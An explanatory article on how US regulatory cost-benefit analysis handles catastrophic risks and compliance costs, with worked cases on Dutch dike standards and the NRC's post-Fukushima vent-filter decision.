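# How regulatory cost-benefit analysis treats catastrophic risks and compliance costs

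## How governments weigh the costs and benefits of a rule

In a cost-benefit analysis, a government adds up, in money, the gains and losses it expects from a rule and compares the result with the alternatives, including having no rule. US federal agencies have had to do this for most of their economically significant rules since the early 1980s. When a rule aims to prevent a disaster, its benefit is the harm it prevents. Its cost is mostly compliance cost, meaning what firms spend on labour, equipment, testing, reporting and delay to obey the rule.

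Suppose a rule costs firms $50 million a year and halves the yearly probability of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how probable the disaster was without it. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) is $100 million a year. The rule removes half of that, so its benefit equals its cost. At 1 in 500, the rule removes $100 million of expected loss a year, for a net benefit of $50 million. But if the agency cannot settle on a probability and leaves the benefit without a number, the summary table includes only the compliance cost and shows a loss of $50 million a year.

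The second of these results shows that the method can account for rare disasters as long as somebody supplies the probability, although critics often accuse it of ignoring them. The rule passes even though a 1-in-500 disaster will probably not happen during the career of anyone who works on the rule.

Regulatory analyses often put no number on a rule's benefits. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in these analyses, observes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits at all. Agencies sometimes omit these figures deliberately. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules, arguing that the old figures implied more certainty than the evidence supported. It would continue to count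 the emissions avoided, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*.

### The American procedure

The requirement to weigh costs and benefits rests mainly on presidential orders. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 (1981) told agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced it with Executive Order 12866 (1993), which sets a somewhat softer test, that benefits justify costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says the administrations of five presidents generally respected Clinton's order. The current administration has left it in place. A 2025 order, reproduced on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, extended the 1993 order's review requirement to independent agencies.

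Under Executive Order 12866, an agency drafting a rule must first identify the problem it intends to address and assess how significant that problem is. Dudley (2023), in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, defended this step as a guard against special interests and the "tunnel vision" of single-mission regulators. Even this first step is difficult for a disaster that has never happened, because the significance of the problem depends largely on a probability that nobody has yet measured.

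The agency's economists then write a regulatory impact analysis. The fullest version is for "economically significant" rules, which OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines chiefly by an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The rule in the running example costs only $50 million, but on the usual reading benefits can also meet the threshold, and at a probability of 1 in 500 they do. An agency that doesn't quantify the benefit could therefore also avoid the duty to analyse it fully, unless the rule qualifies on another ground, such as material harm to a sector of the economy.

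Next the draft and its analysis go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office (OMB) that reviews significant federal rules. OIRA generally has up to 90 days, which it can shorten or extend, and outside parties may ask to meet its staff during the review. Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it, takes public comments, revises it, and sends the final version back to OIRA before issuing it. Opponents can then sue. Since 2025, caps have also limited the total compliance cost of agencies' new rules.

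The stages do not always follow so neatly. EPA proposed new procedures for judging the risks of chemicals in September 2025. A year later, a federal appeals court rejected key parts of EPA's existing approach and took a position close to the new proposal. EPA sent the final rule to OIRA on 4 November 2026. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026), published later that month while the rule was still at OIRA, advises companies on requesting a meeting.

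A rule can stand even if it fails a cost-benefit test. Congress sets the factors that an agency must weigh, and the Clean Air Act, according to Mondaq's article, directs EPA to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits. The presidential orders usually include a clause that bars anyone from enforcing them in court. Judges ask whether the agency obeyed the statute and reasoned sensibly from its record, which includes the impact analysis. The Transportation Department's April 2026 rule on its own procedures, summarised in the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, requires each rulemaking to have a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation for having none. The rule also allows the department to proceed despite a negative result if it explains why.

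### Net benefits, baseline, VSL and discounting

Net benefits are benefits minus costs. For a rule that lowers the yearly probability of a disaster from p₀ to p₁, where the disaster would cause a loss L and the rule costs C a year:

net benefits = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

With p₀ at 1 in 500, p₁ at 1 in 1,000, L at $100 billion and C at $50 million, net benefits are $50 million a year. An analyst who doesn't know p₀ can set net benefits to zero and solve for p₀, which is the idea behind break-even analysis.

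Cost-benefit analysis leaves transfers, such as payments from one person to another or from a taxpayer to the Treasury, out of its totals because one side's gain cancels the other's loss. Leiserson's October 2026 proposal, *Reforming regulation*, describes how this convention can affect a summary table. In 2024 the Treasury announced a set of measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one part, its analysis found only one material effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. Leiserson wants tax and transfer rules exempted from the cost-benefit requirement. He continued to argue for this with Kathleen Bryant in an article that Speck (2026) shared with tax lawyers that November in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*. There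 is a stronger case for including disaster prevention in the table, because the harm a disaster does is a real loss, which the method counts in principle.

Analysts measure costs and benefits against a baseline, which is the world as it would be without the rule. Suppose firms in the running example would spend $20 million of the $50 million anyway, out of prudence, and that this alone would lower the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250. The rule, which lowers it to 1 in 2,000, then adds only $30 million of cost and prevents only $30 million of expected loss, so net benefits are still zero. An analyst who subtracts the effect of the firms' voluntary spending from the benefits, but doesn't subtract the spending itself from the costs, will wrongly report a net loss of $20 million. Robinson also cautions that an agency should separate the effects of its own decision from those Congress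 had already caused by statute, and from early compliance by firms that expected the rule.

Governments put a dollar value on preventing deaths by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. At that value, a disaster that killed 10,000 people and damaged nothing else would count as a $100 billion loss, though it is doubtful that a value based on small individual risks holds at such a scale. The VSL is disputed even for ordinary risks. In 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling it for children. The economist Kip Viscusi told the Commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach,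 a comment quoted in the Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Commission has since withdrawn the doubling.

Discounting converts a future sum into its equivalent today by dividing it by one plus the discount rate, once for each year of waiting. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives an example at 7 percent, in which an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it starts a year later, $175 million after two years and $163 million after three. Over several decades, discounting can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If a rule costs $100 million today and prevents a certain loss of $1 billion in 50 years, its benefit at 7 percent is worth only about $34 million today, less than the rule costs.

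| Discount rate | Value today of $1 billion in 50 years | Net benefits of paying $100 million today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $372 million | +$272 million |
| 3 percent | $228 million | +$128 million |
| 7 percent | $34 million | −$66 million |

The choice of discount rate doesn't affect whether benefits exceed costs in the running example, because each year's spending reduces that same year's risk, and any rate shrinks the cost and the benefit equally. The rate matters when firms must pay early to reduce a risk that is decades away.

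### Which guidance is in force

Agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on how to analyse a rule's costs and benefits. The version of 17 September 2003 uses 3 percent, which reflects how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and 7 percent, which reflects what private investment would have earned. In November 2023, OMB replaced it with a version whose default rate was 2 percent (OMB 2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025), the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025.

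On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate its predecessor. OMB did so on 12 February, six weeks after the 2 percent discount rate had taken effect for the last set of final rules. (Several writers date the rescission to January, the month of the order.) The 2003 circular is therefore in force, with its discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. OMB's list of memoranda shows no later change to the circular up to late June 2026, and no successor is known from the months after that.

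Two documents on Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes and spending, can be mistaken for guidance on regulatory analysis. In April 2025, OMB's director, Vought (2025), restored the circular's 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. A year later, Vought (2026) issued new rates under it in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* and stated that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

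The argument over the right discount rate began before these reversals and will probably continue after them. OMB's first guidelines used 10 percent and the 1992 revision used 7 percent, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). Joseph Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, agreed that 7 percent was too high a default but thought the draft's 1.7 percent was too low, because it drew on years in which central bank policy had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested something like 3 percent, with a range from 2 to 4 or 5 percent. Britain builds its rate from a formula. In Cordes's breakdown, the 3.5 percent that the Treasury used for years was the sum of 1.5 percent for impatience and 2 percent for expected growth. The Treasury cut its headline rate to 3 percent in 2026 after a review by the University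 of York (2026). Evidence narrows the options, but governments still have to choose a rate, and the choice matters a great deal for distant disasters.

The two versions of Circular A-4 also differ on whose losses count. The 2003 text tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 text allowed them to count effects worldwide in some cases. If half of the $100 billion disaster fell on other countries, then at odds of 1 in 1,000 the main table under the 2003 text would show a benefit of $25 million a year against a cost of $50 million, even though the rule breaks even worldwide. Graham and Noe (2026), who both served at OIRA under George W. Bush, note that most of the Biden-era changes to regulatory review are already gone and expect a few to return in modified form.

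### When benefits and costs change places

When governments analyze a rule on a technology, they count the accidents the rule prevents as its benefit and the good things it delays or blocks as part of its cost. This reverses ordinary usage, in which a technology's benefits are the good things it does and its costs include the accidents it causes. Saying that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks can therefore be an argument against a rule, while saying that the rule's benefits outweigh its costs is an argument for it.

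Robinson notes that labeling an effect a cost or a benefit makes no difference to net benefits, as long as each effect has the right sign. The labels do affect totals and ratios. If the rule in the running example, at 1 in 500, also deprives users of $30 million a year in gains from the technology, net benefits are $20 million wherever the analyst puts that loss. But the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.25 ($100 million to $80 million) if the analyst counts the loss as a cost, and 1.4 ($70 million to $50 million) if the analyst subtracts it from benefits.

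When a government repeals a rule, the saved compliance costs count as the benefit and the lost protection counts as the cost. Leaving the lost protection out of the analysis can then make the repeal look better than it is. When EPA ended its limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks, officials claimed savings of over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) found in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure leaves out every benefit of the standards. By one of the agency's own calculations, the repeal could cost billions of dollars.

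### Rare disasters and unknown ones

A tail risk is a possible outcome with a low probability and a very large loss. Analysts can estimate some of these probabilities well enough to use them. For floods, they can use long historical records, and for a complicated system, engineers can calculate the chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. Such estimates may be off by a factor of two or three, which could still reverse the conclusion in the running example, but an agency can publish the range and defend it.

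Deep uncertainty is a situation in which analysts cannot defend any particular probabilities for the outcomes. Suppose competent people estimate the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and no record or model gives a reason to prefer either end. The rule gains $450 million a year at the highest estimate and loses $49.5 million at the lowest. Averaging the two results does not settle the matter, because the evidence gives no basis for choosing the weights. Equal weights produce a gain of about $200 million, while a 1% weight on the higher probability produces a loss of about $44.5 million.

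## What compliance costs include and how accurate the estimates are

The examples so far took the rule's cost of $50 million a year as given. In practice, an agency has to decide which costs to count and then forecast them before any firm has complied.

### Four costs of a rule

Agencies routinely estimate what firms spend directly on complying with a rule, but they usually leave out many of the rule's other costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) lists the costs of environmental rules and notes which ones agencies normally include in their analyses.

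Agencies rarely count what the government spends on monitoring and enforcement. One inspectorate enforces many rules, so analysts struggle to assign a share of its budget to any one of them. They also assume that this spending is small compared with industry's.

A rule can also reduce output by raising prices. If electricity becomes more expensive, so does everything that factories make with it, and people buy less. Agencies seldom estimate these effects for a single rule. Two modelling studies from 1990, cited by Harrington and colleagues, estimated that the long-run cost of regulation to society was 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending. With that markup, the rule in the running example would cost $65 million to $75 million a year, and the yearly probability of disaster at which it breaks even would rise from 1 in 1,000 to between about 1 in 770 and 1 in 670. But nobody had tested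 such models against real outcomes, and Harrington and colleagues expected the effect to be negligible for most rules confined to one sector.

Slower innovation is the hardest cost to measure. Engineers who work on compliance are not developing products, and investors may avoid an industry that expects more rules. Agencies normally do not estimate this cost, or the value of cleaner technology that a rule may stimulate. They also omit the cost of distracted managers and interrupted production. Some researchers have tried to estimate these hidden costs by comparing firms' reported spending on pollution control with their total production costs. A study of the steel industry found that total costs rose by up to $12 for each reported dollar. Another study, covering 11 industries, found that they rose by only 80 cents, which implies savings elsewhere in the plant.

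### Where the figures come from

Analysts estimate the cost of paperwork by multiplying the hours it takes by an hourly wage. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), a yearly survey of regulation from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, uses this method for the forms that independent agencies require. Crews assumes a wage of $35 an hour and gets a cost of $32.5 billion a year, which implies about 930 million hours of paperwork.

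To estimate equipment costs, engineers price a suitable technology for a typical plant and multiply by the number of plants. If 100 plants must each spend $200,000, the total is $20 million. If the rule turns out to cover 150 plants, the total is $30 million, even though the engineers priced the equipment correctly.

Most of the inputs to cost estimates come from the regulated firms, because they know their own processes and the options for changing them. When EPA wrote its rules for pulp and paper mills, it asked for help from the industry's main trade association, which could collect cost data from its members or pass on the agency's questionnaire. The contractors who carry out EPA's cost studies often hire former industry employees. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to OMB, objects that firms have an incentive to exaggerate,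 that the samples are sometimes extremely small, and that outsiders often cannot check the data because they are confidential.

Firms can also overestimate costs without meaning to. A company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of complying with a rule that may never take effect, so it quotes the price of off-the-shelf equipment. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.

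Researchers can estimate compliance costs from payrolls instead of asking firms or agencies. A study that Crews cites used data on job tasks from 2002 to 2014 and concluded that the average US firm spends between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance. The range is wide because it is unclear which tasks count as compliance work.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Agencies rarely go back to check their forecasts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, looked for later studies of 101 economically significant EPA rules issued from 1981 to 1998 and found them for only five (GAO, *Environmental Protection*, 1999).

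In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of the actual costs, usually by academics. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's error range or within 25 percent of the forecast. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. But at EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. The totals were wrong mainly because the rules removed less pollution than the agencies expected, so firms spent less than forecast and the public got less protection.

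OMB then looked at costs and benefits together in *The Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005), which covers 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996 and uses the same 25 percent standard.

| Agency's forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

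To compare benefit-cost ratios, OMB assumed that any forecast nobody had checked was accurate. When it excluded the rules with unchecked forecasts, 32 remained. The ratios were too high for 15 of them and too low for 9, so overestimates were still more common. The agencies in this sample therefore made their rules look better than they were. They did so by overstating benefits, since their cost estimates were also slightly too high overall, which would have lowered the ratios.

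Harrington and colleagues had found that rules were about as likely to prove more cost-effective than forecast as less. Their result differs from OMB's partly because OMB excluded nine cases in their sample where the forecast did not come from a US federal agency. Seven of those nine rules proved more cost-effective than forecast. OMB's own finding that costs tend to be overestimated depends entirely on one study of appliance efficiency standards. Both samples consist of rules that someone happened to have studied.

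Even for a single rule, whether the cost forecast was too high or too low can be a matter of judgement. OSHA set a standard for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, and firms spent far less on it than the agency had forecast, mainly because they did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues count a forecast as too high when low compliance keeps spending below it. OMB classified the forecast as too low, reasoning that the required engineering controls had proved infeasible and that meeting the standard would have cost more than OSHA supposed.

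Later work has added cases without settling how accurate the estimates are. EPA (2014) carried out four retrospective case studies, which Wolverton, an economist at the agency, says covered five regulations under a common framework. The scarcity of comprehensive data on the cost of treatment technologies often limited what the studies could establish. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, drew 34 comparisons from nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports that 10 of that project's benefit forecasts were too high, 6 were too low and 6 were about right.

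*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 significant EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA had assumed. Only a few of the studies allowed any conclusion about a rule's total cost.

### Whether the overestimates show a bias

Simpson, an EPA economist, argued that these counts do not prove that regulators' cost forecasts are biased. A forecast is unbiased if it equals the average of the possible outcomes. When a few outcomes are very expensive, most outcomes fall below that average. In his example, the cost per plant and the number of plants are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The total cost, which is their product, averages 0.25, so an agency that always forecast 0.25 would be unbiased, but its forecast would be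 too high about 60 percent of the time.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the agency forecasts $100 million. The ratio is 2 in one case and two-thirds in the other, so it averages 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased.

Simpson instead fitted a line relating forecasts to outcomes. Unbiased forecasts should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one. He could find usable figures for only 18 regulations. The slope for these was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and he could not reject the hypothesis of no bias.

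His test is weak, as he partly concedes. By the usual calculation, the slope could lie between about 0.77 and 1.13, so a sizeable bias is possible. Eight of the 18 regulations came from a Dutch programme whose forecasts were unusually accurate, and only one came from EPA. His point about skewed costs is stronger. It could easily explain OMB's count of 16 overestimates to 12 underestimates, but it less easily explains the 14 to 3 that Harrington and colleagues found.

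### Why forecasts miss

The usual explanation for overestimates is that firms find cheaper ways to comply after the agency makes its forecast. When EPA analysed the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the compound that most new American car air conditioners used a few years later. Sometimes the innovation is simple. Officials once set a limit on a contaminant in cattle after estimating that it would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adjusted and had to destroy only three cows.

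Firms need time to innovate, however, and their protests may secure that time by delaying a rule. If they then comply cheaply, their warnings of ruin look false in retrospect, but Harrington and colleagues point out that the cost might have been close to the firms' forecast if the rule had taken effect at once.

Rulemaking procedures can also raise cost estimates. Many statutes require a standard that firms can meet with available technology, so the agency estimates the cost of a technology it can defend in court. Firms use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper. Agencies sometimes soften a rule days before issuing it without recalculating the cost. The firms that will have to pay usually point out when an estimate is too low, but few people have a reason to complain when one is too high.

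Agencies underestimate costs when they leave out something a rule covers. In three of five hazardous waste rules that Fraas reviewed with Randall Lutter in 1996, EPA had left out toxic wastes such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it was unsure whether the rules applied to them. The rules did apply, and when EPA later exempted these wastes, it estimated the saving at $200 million. Agencies can also wrongly assume that companies will adopt new technology. OSHA's standard for lead in the workplace assumed new smelting methods, but the only US smelter to use one of them went bankrupt, and employers relied on respirators instead.

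An incorrect baseline can make a cost estimate too high or too low. Forecasts for the 1990 programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. The programme itself therefore caused fewer reductions than forecast, which lowered both its cost and its benefits.

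### The argument that official analyses favour regulation

Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, thinks the guidance itself can bias an analysis. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), she objected that OMB had designed parts of the 2023 Circular A-4 "to steer analytical results to support this administration's policy preferences". She is especially sceptical of large net benefits that depend on assuming that people misjudge their own interests. If an efficient appliance would save its owner so much money, people should already be buying it. If they aren't, the agency may have overlooked something they value.

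Crews argues that direct outlays understate what a rule costs because the largest losses are opportunities that nobody took, which no outsider can calculate. He puts the yearly cost of federal regulation at about $2.15 trillion and wants Congress to adopt a regulatory budget, but he calls the figure a placeholder and says the true total is immeasurable. In *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations*, the Congressional Research Service agrees that adding up agencies' own estimates probably gives too low a total, but warns that broader models meant to capture indirect costs depend entirely on their assumptions.

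By contrast, *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, attributes inflated cost estimates to poor information from industry.

Agencies tend to overstate benefits, but they don't appear to understate the costs they count. Retrospective studies cannot show whether including the omitted costs would reverse the finding about costs. Benefit figures are also missing more often than cost figures. Of the 330 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, Crews counts 134 that mainly moved money through federal programmes. Among the rest, 116 had a cost figure, but only 50 had figures for both costs and benefits.

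### Are costs certain and benefits speculative?

Cost estimates are uncertain. Among Simpson's 18 regulations, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. In OMB's sample, EPA overestimated the cost of one pesticide restriction on strawberries by a factor of 24. Benefit forecasts were somewhat less accurate. In the same sample, agencies were within 25 percent on 10 of the 27 costs that researchers had checked and on 6 of the 26 benefits. These counts exclude 13 pesticide rules, because a ban achieves its forecast reduction almost by definition.

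These are mostly benefits that people can observe within a few years, such as injuries avoided or tons of pollution removed. The benefits of a rule against a rare disaster are harder to observe. In the running example, the chance of getting through ten years without the disaster is about 99 percent if the rule does nothing and 99.5 percent if it works, so a decade without a disaster is almost no evidence of whether the rule works. Firms' spending, by contrast, will show up in their accounts within a year or two.

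Errors in the cost estimate can still change whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If the true cost were half or double the forecast of $50 million, the rule's break-even probability would be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500, respectively. But that is only a fourfold range, while competent estimates of the disaster's probability in the earlier example differed by a factor of 1,000.

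## Expected loss: disasters whose probability can be estimated

The evidence on floods, reactor accidents and train crashes is enough to narrow that range a great deal, but the estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953, a storm flood broke through the dikes in the southwest of the Netherlands. It killed more than 1,800 people and caused damage of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be.

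Engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest flood observed at the site. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, pointed out that no dike is completely safe, because a higher flood is always possible. He therefore looked for the dike height that minimizes the sum of the building cost and the expected loss from floods.

Raising a dike by X metres costs kX, where k is the cost per metre. (There is also a fixed cost of starting work, which affects whether to build but not how high.) Tide records at Hook of Holland suggested that each extra metre cuts the flood probability by the same proportion. If the yearly probability is p today, it becomes p·exp(−aX) after the work, where a is the rate at which height reduces it. A flood destroys property worth V, so the expected loss each year is p·exp(−aX)·V. To cover that loss every year for ever,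 the government would need a fund equal to the yearly loss divided by the discount rate d. At 2 percent, for instance, it takes 50 guilders to pay out one guilder a year. Hence:

total cost = kX + p·exp(−aX)·V/d

One more metre costs k. It reduces the fund at a rate of a·p·exp(−aX)·V/d per metre, which is large for a low dike and shrinks as the dike rises. The total is smallest where the two are equal:

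k = a·p·exp(−aX)·V/d

Solving for X gives the best height to add:

X = (1/a)·ln(a·p·V/(k·d))

Van Dantzig chose cautious values for the constants. The existing dikes had a yearly flood probability p of 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. He set a at 2.6 per metre, V at 10 billion guilders and k at 42 million guilders per metre. For d he used 2 percent, the interest rate minus the growth rate of the wealth behind the dikes. With these values, a·p·V is 98.8 million and k·d is 840,000, so their ratio is about 118. The natural logarithm of 118 is 4.77, and dividing by 2.6 gives an extra height of 1.83 metres. This would cost 77 million guilders and cut the yearly flood probability to about 1 in 31,000. The fund needed to cover future losses would fall from 1.9 billion guilders to 16 million.

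The best dike height is not very sensitive to errors in the probability. If the true probability today were ten times higher, the best dike would be only 89 centimetres taller and cost another 37 million guilders. Doubling the value of the property, or halving the discount rate, adds 27 centimetres. Errors have limited effect because the best height depends on the logarithm of these quantities and the government can choose any height. A regulator who must either impose a rule or drop it can't make such small adjustments, so errors can matter more.

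The statistics were weaker than they appear in the formula. Reliable tide records began only in 1888, so van Dantzig used about 65 years of data to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in tens of thousands of years. The highest floods on record also tended to lie above the line that fitted the rest. His colleagues found that halving the probability of a flood took 25 centimetres of extra height for storms that had followed one particular track, compared with 21 centimetres for all storms.

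He dealt with this by taking the worst plausible value of every constant. He also allowed for the slow sinking of the dikes and doubled the loss to cover deaths and disruption. These assumptions gave a dike height of 6.73 metres above the reference level, compared with 4.25 metres at the time. He thought the combination too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres.

Van Dantzig did not want to put a price on lives. Any sum that seemed acceptable would have raised the dikes only slightly, and he thought it made no sense to add a centimetre for that reason. He left the choice of a multiplier to the authorities. He also doubted that such a decision should be based on expected loss, since a country faces too few such disasters for the average to be an obvious guide.

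### The Dutch standards since 2017

Under van Dantzig's formula, each time the government raises a dike, it restores the same flood probability. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called this solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. As people build more behind a dike, the same flood does more damage. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) therefore recommends keeping the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, which means the flood probability must fall over time. If wealth grows by 2 percent a year, the potential damage doubles in about 35 years. With van Dantzig's constants, the dike then needs another 27 centimetres to keep the expected loss the same.

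In *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, Kind (2014) calculated efficient standards for the whole country with newer estimates of flood risk. For most flood defences, the standards that took effect on 1 January 2017 combine a cost-benefit test with a maximum risk of death for any individual, according to Westerhof (2019). The Delta Programme, the government's flood protection programme, sets this "base level of protection" at 0.001 percent a year, or 1 in 100,000.

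The cost-benefit test and the individual risk limit can give different answers, because cost-benefit analysis favours the most protection where a flood would do the most damage. In van Dantzig's model, the flood probability after the best heightening is k·d/(a·V), which depends on the value of the property but not on how safe the dike was before. If a rural polder contains property worth only 100 million guilders and its dike costs as much to raise as the one above, the best probability is about 1 in 310, and the best heightening is only 6 centimetres. If a flood would kill 1 in every 100 residents, each of them faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 31,000, three times the Dutch limit. Meeting the limit means cutting the flood probability to 1 in 1,000, which takes about half a metre. For a dike that protects a rich city, the cost-benefit test would usually require more protection than the individual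 limit does.

The resulting legal standards, set separately for each of more than 200 stretches of dike, range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, according to the trade site Dutch Water Sector. The old standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 10,000 and referred to water levels, while the new ones refer to the probability that the defence fails, which may happen before water reaches the top.

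This is probably the best that cost-benefit analysis of disasters can do. The Dutch still paid heavily to prevent floods that almost nobody alive will see, and the analysis gave them a reason to protect some places more than others. The individual limit corrects a result that many people would find unfair. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, which describes the calculations, still calls the choice of standards ultimately political.

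### How regulators estimate the risk of a reactor accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has far less experience of disasters. The worst American accident at a power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, badly damaged the core, but the containment building held and very little radioactive material escaped. Engineers therefore estimate the frequency of larger accidents by working out the sequences of failures that could lead to them.

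Suppose a plant loses all its normal and backup electricity once in 1,000 years on average, and its crew then fails to cool the core by other means one time in 50. The core would melt this way once in 50,000 years on average, a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Real models include many such sequences of events, involving earthquakes, broken equipment and operator mistakes. Further models estimate how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it and how large a dose people receive.

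NRC's economists convert the dose into money. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. In 2012, NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. If a safety device prevents an average of 8.2 person-rem a year, the benefit is $16,400 a year. The present value of that benefit over a reactor's remaining 25 years is about $290,000 at a discount rate of 3 percent.

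The NRC also applies its backfit rule to new requirements on existing reactors. A change must substantially increase public safety, and that increase must justify the cost. But if the commission finds that a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it is not allowed to consider the cost.

### The filters that American reactors did not get

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC considered new rules for 31 American reactors with similar containment buildings. Operators can open a vent to keep pressure from bursting the containment, but after a meltdown the vent also releases radioactive material. A filter would catch most of it. NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, part of a staff paper sent to the commissioners in November 2012, compared filters with a cheaper upgrade that would only make the vents strong enough to work during a meltdown.

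At the best-estimate accident frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the filter's benefits came to about $1.3 million per reactor. Of this, $600,000 was avoided damage outside the plant, $430,000 was avoided damage on the site, and the rest was avoided radiation dose. The filter would cost $15 million to install and $1.1 million to operate, plus a small amount for the NRC's own work. An accident would have to be about 12 times as likely for the filter to break even.

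The staff then varied the assumptions. The last two rows below combine figures they gave separately for a very large release, including $33 billion of damage outside the plant.

| Assumptions | Benefits per reactor | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| Accident ten times as likely | $13.4 million | −$2.7 million |
| Ten times as likely, $4,000 per person-rem | $16.5 million | +$0.4 million |
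| Best-estimate frequency, very large release | $14.8 million | −$1.3 million |
| Very large release, $4,000 per person-rem | $17.7 million | +$1.5 million |

The filter passes the cost-benefit test only if at least two assumptions are changed in its favour, and some of those consulted thought it would cost $30 million to $45 million, which would make it even harder to justify. On the other hand, the best estimate is a weighted average over many possible accidents, one of which involved containment failure but caused only $850 million of damage outside the plant. The staff also left possible shutdowns of other reactors, like those in Japan after Fukushima, out of the main table and treated them as a sensitivity case.

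The staff nevertheless recommended filters. They argued that a reactor should have several independent layers of protection, and that these containments were too likely to fail once a core had melted. Most countries with the same types of reactor already had filters or planned to install them. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* found that the numerical results were very sensitive to the assumptions, and therefore gave weight to the unquantified benefits.

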